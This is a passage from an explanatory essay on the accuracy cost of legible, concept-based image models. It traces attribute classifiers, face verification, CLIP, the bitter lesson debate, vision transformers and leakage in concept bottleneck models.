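| Leopard | 1, 0, 1 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 3.50 |
| Rat | 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336 | 0.64 |
| Hippopotamus | 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.056 | 0.11 |

The program outputs "leopard" without having trained on any leopards. It would do so even if the spots were blurred and the first detector output only 0.4, since that is still above the base rate of 0.3. The scores would then be 2.0 for the leopard and about 1.3 for the rat. But if the Persian cat were also a candidate, the program could not tell it from the rat because their rows are identical, just as the tanager model could not tell females apart.

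Using all 85 attributes, direct attribute prediction correctly identified animals it had never been shown in training 40.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. That was impressive, but not accurate enough for any important use.

The use of named attributes was only one possible cause of the errors. The detectors relied on SIFT and similar hand-designed features, whose weaknesses AlexNet later exposed. The rule for combining attributes was also crude because it multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent. It therefore counted "swims", "has flippers" and "lives in the ocean" as three separate pieces of evidence for a seal, much as MYCIN's weak rules could add up to near certainty.

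Researchers later reran direct attribute prediction with features from a deep network, and it reached about 44% accuracy on animals that were not in the network's own training data. Another method used the same network and attributes but learned how well an image matched a whole row of the attribute table, and it reached about 60%. Much of the original method's weakness therefore lay in its hand-fixed rule rather than in the attributes.

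*Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) came closer to measuring how much information a list of named attributes leaves out. The researchers chose 64 attributes for 20 everyday classes, such as cats, buses and chairs, and people labelled each object individually. A simple classifier given these human labels, rather than the output of detectors, named the correct class only 74% of the time. Cats and dogs could share every attribute on the list. The classifier treated attributes as independent, so a better one might have scored somewhat higher, but it still couldn't have told apart objects with identical labels.

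One of the founding papers on attributes, published the same year they became popular, found its list of named attributes insufficient and added 1,000 unnamed features. Each was trained to split the data arbitrarily, for example with cats on one side and dogs on the other. A later researcher would call unnamed features used alongside named ones a side channel.

Farhadi and colleagues also found that a detector could learn something other than the attribute it was named for. Nearly all the wheels in their training images were on metal vehicles, so a "wheel" detector could succeed by detecting metal and then fail on a wooden carriage. To counter this, they chose features that separated cars with visible wheels from cars without them, and did the same within each other class. On new images, this cut the correlation between the wheel and metal detectors' outputs from 0.56 to 0.28, which was still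 higher than the true correlation of 0.17 between wheels and metal.

### Faces, from named traits to 128 numbers

Face verification allows a longer comparison because researchers used one benchmark throughout. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. The task, which Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) call pair matching, is to determine whether two photographs show the same person. The main test has 6,000 pairs, half of them matching, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

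Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained detectors for 65 attributes, including "male", "round jaw", "bags under eyes" and "wearing lipstick". Another classifier compared the attribute scores of two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person. People chose the attributes, and training produced the detectors and the decision rule, so the system was very nearly a concept bottleneck model, a decade before such models were introduced. Its accuracy was 83.6%, against about 78.5% for the best earlier system, so named concepts were not at a disadvantage at first.

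The same paper describes a second system that doesn't use named attributes. Kumar and colleagues observed that many cues to a person's identity are hard to describe in words, so they trained "simile" detectors to judge how much a part of one face resembled the same part of a reference person's face. A face might have a nose like reference person 7's and eyes unlike person 12's. With 60 reference people, eight face regions and six kinds of image feature, this gave nearly 3,000 detectors, compared with 65 in the system that used named attributes.

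| Year | System | What it compares | Accuracy on LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kumar and colleagues, attributes | 65 named traits | 83.6% |
| 2009 | Kumar and colleagues, similes | Resemblance to parts of 60 reference faces | 84.1% |
| 2009 | Kumar and colleagues, both | Named traits and similes | 85.3% |
| 2012 | Tom-vs-Pete | Face parts, using detectors that tell pairs of people apart | 93.1% |
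| 2013 | High-dimensional LBP | Very many hand-designed texture features | 95.2% |
| 2014 | DeepFace | Features learned from 4.4 million faces | 97.35% |
| 2015 | FaceNet | 128 numbers learned from over 100 million faces | 99.63% |
| | People, faces only | | 97.5% |
| | People, whole photographs | | 99.2% |

The benchmark's rules let later systems use different amounts of outside data, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, by 2013, before DeepFace, unnamed features had already removed about 70% of the errors that the attribute system made. That order of events doesn't fit the account in which legible features lost to deep learning. The Tom-vs-Pete figure comes from Berg and Belhumeur's *Tom-vs-Pete Classifiers and Identity-Preserving Alignment*, and Peter Belhumeur had also worked on the attribute system. High-dimensional LBP used local binary patterns, a hand-designed feature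 in the tradition of SIFT that records whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter or darker than it is.

*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) then replaced the designed features with a deep network. But before a face reached the network, a hand-built step located 67 points on it, fitted them to a generic three-dimensional head and turned the face toward the camera. Accuracy fell to 94.3% with only two-dimensional alignment, and to 87.9% with no alignment. With the full alignment but simple LBP features instead of the network, it was 91.4%, well above the attribute system.

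*FaceNet* (2015), from Google, dispensed with the three-dimensional head. Its network turns each face into 128 numbers, and the program treats two faces as the same person if their lists are close enough. Training uses three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. The loss for each trio is

max(0, d(same) − d(different) + 0.2),

where d is the squared distance between two lists. If the matching pair is 0.5 apart and the other pair 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and training moves the lists until the gap is at least 0.2. Nothing in this procedure gives any of the 128 numbers a meaning of its own. A user can learn that two faces are 0.9 apart but not that they differ in the jaw.

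### Did dropping the names help?

The closest thing to a direct test is still the 2009 comparison of attributes with similes, which used the same image features, training method and benchmark for both. The unnamed similes did better by half a percentage point, but results varied between test splits by well over a point. Dropping names therefore brought no clear gain, even though the similes used more than 40 times as many detectors as the 65 named attributes. Combining the two did slightly better than using either alone, which suggests that each captured information the other missed.

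The attribute detectors were unreliable. The "male" detector was right 81% of the time and the "wavy hair" detector 64%. If a detector is right 81% of the time and its errors are independent, it gives the same result for two photographs of one man only 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²). For "wavy hair" the figure is 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The real system used graded scores, which lose less information than yes-or-no results, but those scores were still unreliable. Several attributes, such as "blurry", "flash lighting" and "smiling", also describe the photograph or the moment more than the person.

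The amount of training data also had a large effect. When Taigman and colleagues trained their network on a tenth of the photographs, its error in naming people from its own collection rose from 8.7% to 20.7%. In *FaceNet*, a smaller network accepted 76% of matching pairs after training on 2.6 million images and 85% after training on 26 million, at the same rate of false matches. Another tenfold increase added only about one point. By comparison, Kumar and colleagues needed at least 1,000 labelled examples for each attribute, and paid online workers less than $5,000 for about 125,000 confirmed labels.

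None of these papers trained detectors for named traits with a DeepFace-sized network and millions of faces, and then verified identity from the traits alone. That experiment would show how much of the rise in accuracy from 84% to over 99% was possible with named traits. A large part probably was, given how bad the 2009 detectors were, but the last few points would be harder to gain. To verify faces with 99.6% accuracy, a program has to distinguish people who look very much alike, and it would be hard to tell two clean-shaven brothers of similar age apart using 65 everyday descriptions. A longer list might work, but somebody would have to think of the entries. Martin, in the university course slides *Attributes*, identifies this as the bottleneck, because labels for a given attribute are easy to buy but choosing the attributes takes costly expert knowledge.

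### Language without a list

For unseen classes, researchers first replaced the attribute table with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these lists from text, giving similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. In systems from about 2013, a network learned to place each photograph near the embedding of its class name. The word "hippopotamus" already had an embedding learned from text, so the program could recognise a hippopotamus if the network placed its photograph nearby, and nobody had to specify attributes such as whether hippopotamuses are furry. The drawback was that words used in similar contexts don't always name things that look alike.

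*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that took the idea much further by learning from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 images and their texts and adjusts both networks so that true pairs get similar lists and false pairs get dissimilar ones.

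To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence for each possible class, such as "A photo of a leopard", and CLIP picks the sentence whose list of numbers is closest to the photograph's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, while an earlier system of this type reached 11.5%. These figures count only the program's first guess, so they are not comparable with AlexNet's five-guess error rate. CLIP also made 95% fewer errors than the earlier system on aYahoo, the collection of new object types that Farhadi and colleagues had assembled to test their attributes.

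Radford and colleagues point out that "zero-shot" used to mean recognising classes that were absent from training, while they use it for datasets the model has not trained on. CLIP therefore did not exactly beat direct attribute prediction at its own task, since its 400 million captioned training images surely include many leopards. With enough data, classes without pictures became rare.

CLIP still relied on human language, but not on a fixed list of 85 attributes. Radford and colleagues collected its images using 500,000 search terms, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and the captions contained far more than those terms. A user can add a class by typing a phrase. Class names can be ambiguous, though. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Careful wording and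 averaging over many phrasings raised accuracy by almost five points. Even with an open vocabulary, CLIP didn't detect every concept well. It was weak at counting objects, reading satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph nodes.

CLIP also gave up the dependence on named attributes that made earlier models legible. In direct attribute prediction, the answer "leopard" depends on the value for "spotted", so changing the value can change the answer. A user can ask CLIP whether a photograph matches "a spotted animal", but its choice of "leopard" doesn't depend on the reply. People use words to query CLIP and read its answers, but the numbers in between have no names. Many concept bottleneck models now get their labels from vision-language models descended from CLIP, and their designers have to restore the dependence on named attributes.

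The best face recognition systems have made almost no errors on LFW for years, and developers now test on far larger collections. On ImageNet, accuracy with a single guess has been around 90% since the early 2020s, and by 2025 open CLIP-style models reached about 85% without training on ImageNet's labels. In 2026, people mostly encounter image recognition in general-purpose models that answer questions about a photograph in ordinary language. None of these systems uses SIFT or a fixed table of attributes.

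### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). His first example was the convolutional network, then the great success of learning in vision. He pointed out that people designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in the frame, and that making a network learn this would increase the computation by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture, the training method and the labels, so Brooks considered it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human ingenuity. He wanted to judge a method by all the resources it uses, including the data, the electricity and the human work that had only moved elsewhere.

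Sutton had already conceded that modern networks keep convolution, so its survival doesn't refute him, but we still need to explain why this piece of human knowledge lasted when SIFT did not. Part of the reason is that convolution specifies very little. It assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in another, so the network can use the same filter across the whole image. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, whereas learning a separate one for each position in a 224 × 224 image would take about 450,000. The network learns what the pattern is, so the designers didn't have to specify features such as wings or wheels.

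A useful test, from a reader's comment under the post, is whether built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does well on this test because a bird moved ten pixels to the left is still a bird. The list of 64 attributes, however, ruled out any solution that depended on telling a cat from a dog with the same attributes.

Even convolution relies on an assumption that sometimes fails, which is that the same filters suit every region of an image. Taigman and colleagues aligned their face images so that the eyes were always in the same place, and the assumption no longer held. They used ordinary convolution in the early layers but let three later layers learn different filters for each position. They explain that they could use the extra weights only because their dataset was so large. More recently, networks that build in even less about images have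 outperformed convolutional ones at large scale.

Brooks's argument about labels is stronger. He describes a network that read a stop sign with some tape on it as a speed limit sign, a mistake he thinks no person would make because people know that stop signs are red. A network could learn to judge colours properly from a big enough training set, but he argues that creating such a set builds in human knowledge as much as adding a colour-correcting stage would. This is fair, and it applies to every successful system here. People labelled AlexNet's photographs and DeepFace's faces, and wrote CLIP's captions.

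Whoever draws up an attribute list must think of every distinction the model will need before training starts. The people who wrote CLIP's captions were describing their own pictures, and together they supplied distinctions that no designer had asked for. The objection to concept layers therefore has to be that they rely on a short list fixed in advance, not that they contain human knowledge, since CLIP contains far more of it.

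## Why does hand-specified structure fall behind as data and compute grow?

In face verification, methods based on named traits led the field in 2009 but had fallen well behind methods based on unnamed features by 2013. The standard explanation from statistical learning theory is that an assumption helps while data are scarce and hurts once they are plentiful. The theory also allows for assumptions that never start to hurt, so it can explain why some hand-built structure lasts, which Sutton's history does not.

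### Approximation error and estimation error

A model's design determines a family of functions, one for each possible setting of its weights, and training picks one of them. Approximation error is the gap between the best function in the family and the best possible predictor. Estimation error is the gap between the function training picks and the best one in the family, and it arises because the training sample is limited. More data reduces estimation error but does not change approximation error.

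Building an assumption into a model removes functions from the family it can represent. With fewer candidates left, training needs fewer examples to find a good one, so estimation error falls. But if the assumption is wrong, the removed functions include the best ones, and approximation error rises.

In an invented example, two models learn a task from n labelled examples. The structured model has an error rate of 0.10 + n^(−0.5), and the free model has an error rate of 0.02 + 4n^(−0.5). The constant is the error that remains however much data the model gets. The other term is estimation error, which halves whenever the amount of data quadruples. For any n, the free model has four times as much estimation error because it has more to learn.

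| Examples (n) | Structured, floor 0.10 | Free, floor 0.02 | Structured, floor 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.420 | 0.120 |
| 1,406 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 | 0.033 | 0.023 |

With 100 examples, the structured model makes fewer than half as many errors as the free one. The two error rates are equal where 3n^(−0.5) = 0.08, at about 1,406 examples. By 100,000 examples, the structured model makes three times as many errors as the free one, and more data can hardly improve it because its error rate has almost reached its floor.

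The last column keeps the structured model's quick start but lowers its floor to 0.02. The free model never overtakes it and needs 16 times as much data to match it. The structured model's lead shrinks from 0.30 at 100 examples to less than 0.01 at 100,000, so people might eventually stop using the structure even though it still helps.

Whether the bitter lesson holds in this example depends entirely on the floor. That is a problem for the second step of the argument against concept layers, that the failures happened because people specified the structure by hand, since people can also specify true structure by hand. The step is easier to defend as the claim that general methods overtook structure that ruled out good solutions, as hand-written structure for complicated subjects usually does.

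The timing of the crossover also depends on how far apart the floors are. It comes at 1,406 examples if they differ by 0.08, at 90,000 if they differ by 0.01, and at 9 million if they differ by 0.001. Structure that is nearly right can therefore stay ahead for a very long time. This may be part of the reason phonemes lasted for decades in speech recognition, and it partly answers Nielsen's complaint that Sutton's "ultimately" is vague.

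Physics offers the best candidates for structure that does not raise the lowest error a model can reach. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Rotating a molecule in empty space does not change its energy, so the predicted energy should not change either. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes the argument, made in response to Sutton, that symmetries and conservation laws "are not heuristics but truths about the world". Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries.

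Even so, researchers in this field disagree about whether to build in more physics or collect more data. Building in correct structure can be unnecessary if a network would learn it anyway. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites a finding that transformers, which have no such symmetries built in, sometimes learn to respect them more closely than networks designed to do so.

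Researchers usually can't work out a design's floor in advance. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), choosing an architecture for a given dataset is still largely a matter of trial and error. The formulas in the example can therefore help us think about past cases, but not predict the next one.

Sutton wrote about computation and the example is about data, but the two usually grow together. Training on more examples takes more computation, and a chess program that plays against itself uses computation to generate examples. More computation also allows a larger network, which can represent more functions, so the free model's error floor falls too. A structured model can also use a larger network, but its error floor can't fall below the limit its assumption sets.

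### What a list of concepts leaves out

For a concept layer, the main source of that limit is the vocabulary. The layer computes its concept values c from the input x, and no calculation on x can add information about the answer y that x did not already contain. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(y; c) ≤ I(y; x),

where I is mutual information. The difference between the two sides is the information about the answer that remains in the photograph after someone has read off all the concept values. In a sufficient concept set the difference is zero, so a rule that sees only the concepts can in principle do as well as one that sees the whole photograph.

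Whether a list of concepts is enough depends on the question. Two concepts that are enough to tell male tanagers apart are no use for estimating a bird's age. A narrow classifier therefore needs a much shorter list than a general-purpose language model, whose users may ask about almost anything.

The inequality also applies to every layer of an ordinary network. Every network has to discard information, because most of what is in a photograph is irrelevant to the species. An ordinary network learns during training what to discard, based on the effect on its answers, whereas whoever wrote the list for a concept layer has decided much of this beforehand.

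A model that discards information can still be more accurate in practice. With only a few hundred examples, a simple rule may learn more from ten clean concept values than a network learns from 50,000 pixels. The pixels contain at least as much information, but the network has to learn to extract it. A concept layer can thus reduce the rule's estimation error while raising the lowest achievable error. However, training the concept detectors also requires concept labels.

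Suppose a model must identify 20 equally common bird species from four yes-or-no concepts, and its concept detectors never make a mistake. Four concepts have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The model chooses a species from the combination alone, so it gives the same answer for every bird with that combination and can name at most 16 of the 20 species. It gets every bird of the other species wrong, so its error rate can't fall below 4/20, or 20%.

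The shortage can also be measured in bits. Identifying one of 20 equally likely species takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, but four yes-or-no values hold at most 4. More photographs, a larger detector or a more complicated rule would not change this. A fifth concept would raise the number of possible codes to 32, but it would have to separate the species that shared a code. "Has feathers" would not help, because it is true of every bird.

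The 80% limit assumes hard values, and soft values can escape it.

Real concept lists usually allow enough combinations of attributes to give every class its own. Farhadi and colleagues' 64 attributes allow about 18 billion billion combinations for only 20 classes, yet a cat and a dog could still share the same combination. The number of combinations is therefore only an upper limit on how many classes a list can distinguish, and the actual number depends on which distinctions the list contains.

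Designers can also lower the floor by adding a missing concept. Sutton's argument applies most directly when people have to add concepts by hand while everything else in the model improves with computation. It applies less clearly if a program adds concepts as the model grows, because the vocabulary is then no longer a fixed part of the design.

### Three ways the cost could change with scale

Legibility cost is the loss in performance of a legible model compared with an otherwise equal unconstrained one, at the same computation. If L is the loss, or the error rate, and C is the amount of computation,

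Δ(C) = L_legible(C) − L_free(C).

A positive Δ means that the legible model is worse. A single measurement is not enough to predict how Δ will change in larger models, and that change matters more for the argument than Δ's current size.

The performance gap between the two models shrinks to zero if they have the same floor but the legible one learns more slowly. The legible model still needs more computation to reach any given level of performance. The gap stays constant if the legible model has a higher floor and otherwise improves at the same pace. It grows if the legible model has a higher floor but starts out ahead, or behind by less than the difference between the floors.

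The bitter lesson implies that Δ grows with computation. Built-in knowledge helps at first, so Δ starts below zero. It then crosses zero and keeps rising, because L_free continues to fall after L_legible has nearly reached its floor. The first structured model in the table follows this pattern. If n stands in for computation, Δ is −0.22 at 100 examples, zero at 1,406, 0.05 at 10,000 and 0.07 at 100,000. It never exceeds 0.08, the difference between the floors, so Δ can keep rising and still be bounded.

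If the gap in error between legible and free models shrank towards zero over a wide range of computation, that would be good evidence that concept layers are an exception to the lesson. A constant gap is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the legible model needs a growing multiple of the free model's resources. Suppose the free model's error rate is 0.02 + 4n^(−0.5), where n is the number of training examples, and the legible model's is always 0.01 higher. With 10,000 examples the legible model reaches 0.07, which the free model reaches with 6,400. With a million examples it reaches 0.034, which the free model reaches with about 82,000. The legible model therefore needs about 1.6 times as much data in the first comparison and 12 times as much in the second, although the gap in error, Δ, is 0.01 in both.

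Guide Labs claims that its own language models have "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty." The significance of this claim depends largely on which quantity is fixed.

### Vision transformers and convolution

The previous cases compared systems that differed in several ways at once, often years apart. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) measured something much closer to the two curves in the invented example. It compared convolutional networks with a vision transformer, which has far fewer built-in assumptions about images.

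A transformer is a network in which each part of the input can exchange information with every other part. It was already the standard design for language when the vision transformer applied it to images. The vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and processes them like the words of a sentence. At that size, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. Each patch gets a learned list of numbers that marks its position, but at the start of training these lists don't encode which patches are neighbours. The network has to learn that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, whereas convolution builds in such relations at every layer.

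The researchers trained vision transformers and convolutional networks on random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million labelled photographs, using the same settings for each subset. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use the resulting features on ImageNet. A small transformer did much worse than a standard convolutional network that needed a similar amount of computation when both were trained on 9 million photographs, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. A larger pair showed the same reversal, and the convolutional networks' performance levelled off sooner.

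On the full collection, where the amount of data no longer limited performance, the vision transformers needed roughly two to four times less computation to reach the same average performance across five datasets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried hybrids, which feed the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. The hybrids did slightly better when computation was limited, but the difference disappeared in larger models. This surprised the researchers, who had thought convolution might help at any size.

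The transformers had learned some of what convolution builds in. After training, patches that were close together or in the same row or column had similar position numbers. Some parts of the early layers gathered information only from nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does, while others drew on most of the image. Writing the two-dimensional layout into the position numbers by hand brought no significant gain.

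Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that a later convolutional design, trained on an even larger collection, roughly matched vision transformers that had used similar computation. Some of the gap seen in 2020 may therefore have come from other features of the older convolutional networks, so the 2020 crossover does not prove that convolution has a much higher floor. This would fit a prior that is very nearly true, because the floors then differ little and the crossover is hard to locate.

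Dropping convolution also did not make networks less legible, because convolution specifies where a network looks for patterns but does not name them. The experiment is good evidence that a useful assumption can become unnecessary or even harmful with more data, but testing legibility would require training the same design with and without named concepts on 9 million, 30 million and 90 million photographs.

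### Where data stay scarce

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in 2019 that the right amount of structure depends on the amount of data. With plenty of data, a model can do without most human assumptions, but with little data, human knowledge has to fill the gaps. In *Deep Learning from Small Data* (2016), Welling had already proposed three remedies for scarce data: combine deep networks with models of how the data arise, use Bayesian methods, and build in symmetries. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) similarly states that a smaller sample and a harder problem call for stronger built-in assumptions.

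Welling's argument is consistent with the theory. He is describing the part of the table above the crossover, where the structured model does better, and some problems stay there. If a disease has only 1,000 recorded patients, the first structured model has an error rate of 0.132 and the free one 0.146. The free model would do better with 2,000 patients, but more computation doesn't increase the number of patients.

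But data from elsewhere can help. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took networks trained on their large collection and adapted them to 19 varied tasks, including some with medical and satellite images, using only 1,000 examples for each. The largest vision transformer averaged 77.6% and a large convolutional network 76.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. After training on the large collection, the convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images gave it no visible advantage, even though each new task had few examples. A shortage of examples favors hand-specified structure mainly when related data are also scarce, which is harder to argue for photographs and text than for lattice field theory.

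A soft bias, meaning a preference that training can override given enough evidence, is a compromise between fixed structure and none. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* recommends flexible models with a soft bias towards simple solutions, and reports that they are competitive on both small and large datasets. In the worked example's terms, a soft bias provides some of the quick start without raising the floor.

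This compromise suits an assumption meant only to improve accuracy, but a concept layer is also meant to give people names they can trust. If training can change what "black wing" means whenever that improves the answers, a birdwatcher can no longer trust the name. Joint training with a small λ is a soft bias of this kind. A designer who wants dependable names has to hold some of the structure fixed and accept whatever floor comes with it.

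Welling's reply therefore supports concept layers in fields such as rare diseases, if someone can afford the concept labels. It gives little support to concept layers in large language models, which train on trillions of words.

### Many models that are almost equally good

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate. She starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. If many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, some of them may be simple enough to read.

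Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. For a family of models F and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set contains every model f whose training loss is within θ of the lowest in the family:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to this set. Suppose a family contains 1,000 decision trees, the best of which gets 5% of the training examples wrong, and θ is one percentage point. If 40 of the trees have error rates of 6% or less, the ratio is 4%. A hospital could then choose the tree with the fewest questions from those 40 and give up at most one percentage point of training accuracy.

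Semenova and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a simpler family contains a model nearly as accurate as the best model in a larger family, so the simpler family has almost no extra approximation error. They also tested decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 datasets from a public repository. In every dataset, enlarging the family at first reduced the best model's training error. After a certain point, the error hardly changed, while the share of good models in the family fell.

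Searching for the best simple model can be extremely slow, so Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick check beforehand. A researcher runs several very different algorithms on the data, such as logistic regression, random forests and a neural network. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model is worth looking for in it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, recommends this check as a rule of thumb.

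This is a serious objection to the view that constraints always reduce accuracy, but the evidence for it comes mostly from tabular data. Each row of a table might be a patient and each column a measurement such as age or blood pressure. People have already described the world in named concepts before a model is given the data, as they did for MYCIN. A reader can understand all of a short rule over named columns, but not a short rule over pixels, because a reader learns nothing about a bird from "pixel 20,417 is bright".

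Small datasets also make models look more alike. In the worked example, the first structured model is at most one percentage point worse than the free model until about 1,840 examples, then falls steadily further behind. Someone with only 1,500 examples would correctly conclude that the structure barely hurt performance, but that conclusion would not hold for a million examples.

In 2012, AlexNet far outperformed the best system with hand-designed features at classifying images. Rudin's group has since built image classifiers that display similar patches from training photographs as the reason for an answer. On birds, they are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. A person can see from the patches what the model is comparing, but the patches have no names, so these classifiers are not concept layers.

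Many large networks perform almost equally well. Developers can train the same design twice and get different weights with almost the same accuracy, and the best convolutional networks and vision transformers differ very little in accuracy on ImageNet. The Rashomon set is therefore large in this sense, but it may not contain a model that predicts through concepts people can name. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that proving whether the set contains an interpretable model is hard in general. For images and text, the practical way to find out is to build the concept layer and measure Δ.

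## What does a concept layer cost an image classifier?

The loss in performance from making a classifier legible is easiest to measure by comparing two networks that differ only in whether they have a concept layer. Koh and colleagues made this comparison in 2020, and most later work starts from their results. Their concept layers did not worsen predictions on knee x-rays, but lowered accuracy on birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Researchers have since reported small gaps on much larger datasets, but several groups have also found that many models with small gaps use information other than the named concepts.

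### Knee x-rays and birds

The knee task uses 36,369 x-rays from a study of osteoarthritis. The model predicts its severity on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also score, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bird task has 200 species and 112 concepts. The standard model in the table is the same network trained on the answers alone.

| Training | Knees: error in grades (root mean square) | Birds: wrong species |
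|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee x-rays, the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the standard one, and the sequential model matched it with about a quarter of the x-rays. On the bird images, every concept model was less accurate than the standard one, though joint training closed most of the gap. Part of that gain may come from leakage, because jointly trained units can stop representing the concepts they are named after.

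Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for results like the one on knees. They analysed a simple linear problem in which the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. As training data grow, the excess error of an independently trained concept model, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² measure the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and nine times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts, the ratio is 1.09/10, or about 0.11. Excess error here is estimation error, so a concept layer that fits the problem reduces error when training data is limited without raising the error that would remain with unlimited data, as in the last column of the invented example in the previous section.

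The researchers also tested corrections, using true values from the dataset in place of a human expert. On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird data, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of related concepts. Independently trained models gained the most because their rule was trained on true values. But replacing predicted concept values with true ones slightly increased the error of a jointly trained knee model whose concept loss had very little weight (λ = 0.01).

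The concept layer clearly helped in one test. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint concept model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept detectors were trained on it against many backgrounds and depended less on the background.

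### ImageNet and machine-written lists

Asking people to label concepts in ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would be very expensive. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write the list of concepts and CLIP to score the images against it. They describe the result as the first high-performing concept bottleneck model on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 71.95%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50, the kind of convolutional network it was built on.

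In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) also took their concepts from GPT-3, but they left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only a single linear layer on top. Their model reached 83.97% accuracy. Most of the 12-point difference comes from the backbone, the pretrained network that supplies the image features. An ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features also scores about 84%, so the concept layer apparently didn't reduce accuracy on 1,000 classes.

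More recent measurements are less favourable. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of methods called CBM-Suite and compares concept models with a linear probe, a single linear layer trained directly on the backbone's features. All three models in each row below use the same ResNet-50 backbone.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Concept model | Concept model with distillation |
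|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 91.30% | 82.27% | 85.47% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 47.33% | 33.64% | 35.44% |

Distillation trains the concept model both to give the right answers and to imitate the linear probe's scores. Even so, the concept model was about 6 points behind on ImageNet100 and 12 points behind on Places365. These losses are larger than the earlier ImageNet results suggest. One difference is that Tapli and colleagues had changed the design so that the choice of concepts affected accuracy, which it hardly did in several earlier models.

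### How a soft value leaks

The previous section's four-concept model could not exceed 80% accuracy with hard values, but soft values can carry extra information through the same four units. Suppose a model has to distinguish male scarlet tanagers from male American goldfinches using the concept "black wing". Both birds have black wings, so the correct label is 1 for both and can't separate them. But the goldfinch's wings also have white bars, and a soft value could reflect that difference.

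1. The detector learns to separate black-winged birds from all others. Its output depends on how far a photograph lies from the boundary between them.
2. White bars put the goldfinch nearer the boundary, so a typical goldfinch gets 0.73 and a typical tanager 0.95.
3. The rule learns from these outputs and the species names. It finds that values around 0.73 usually belong to goldfinches.
4. The model can now tell the two species apart through a concept that is equally true of both.

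A birdwatcher would read 0.73 as moderate confidence that the wing is black, but the rule uses it as evidence of a goldfinch. If she sees that the wing is plainly black and corrects the value to 1, the model's answer changes to "scarlet tanager", which is wrong. Accurate corrections may have had the same effect in the knee model whose error rose.

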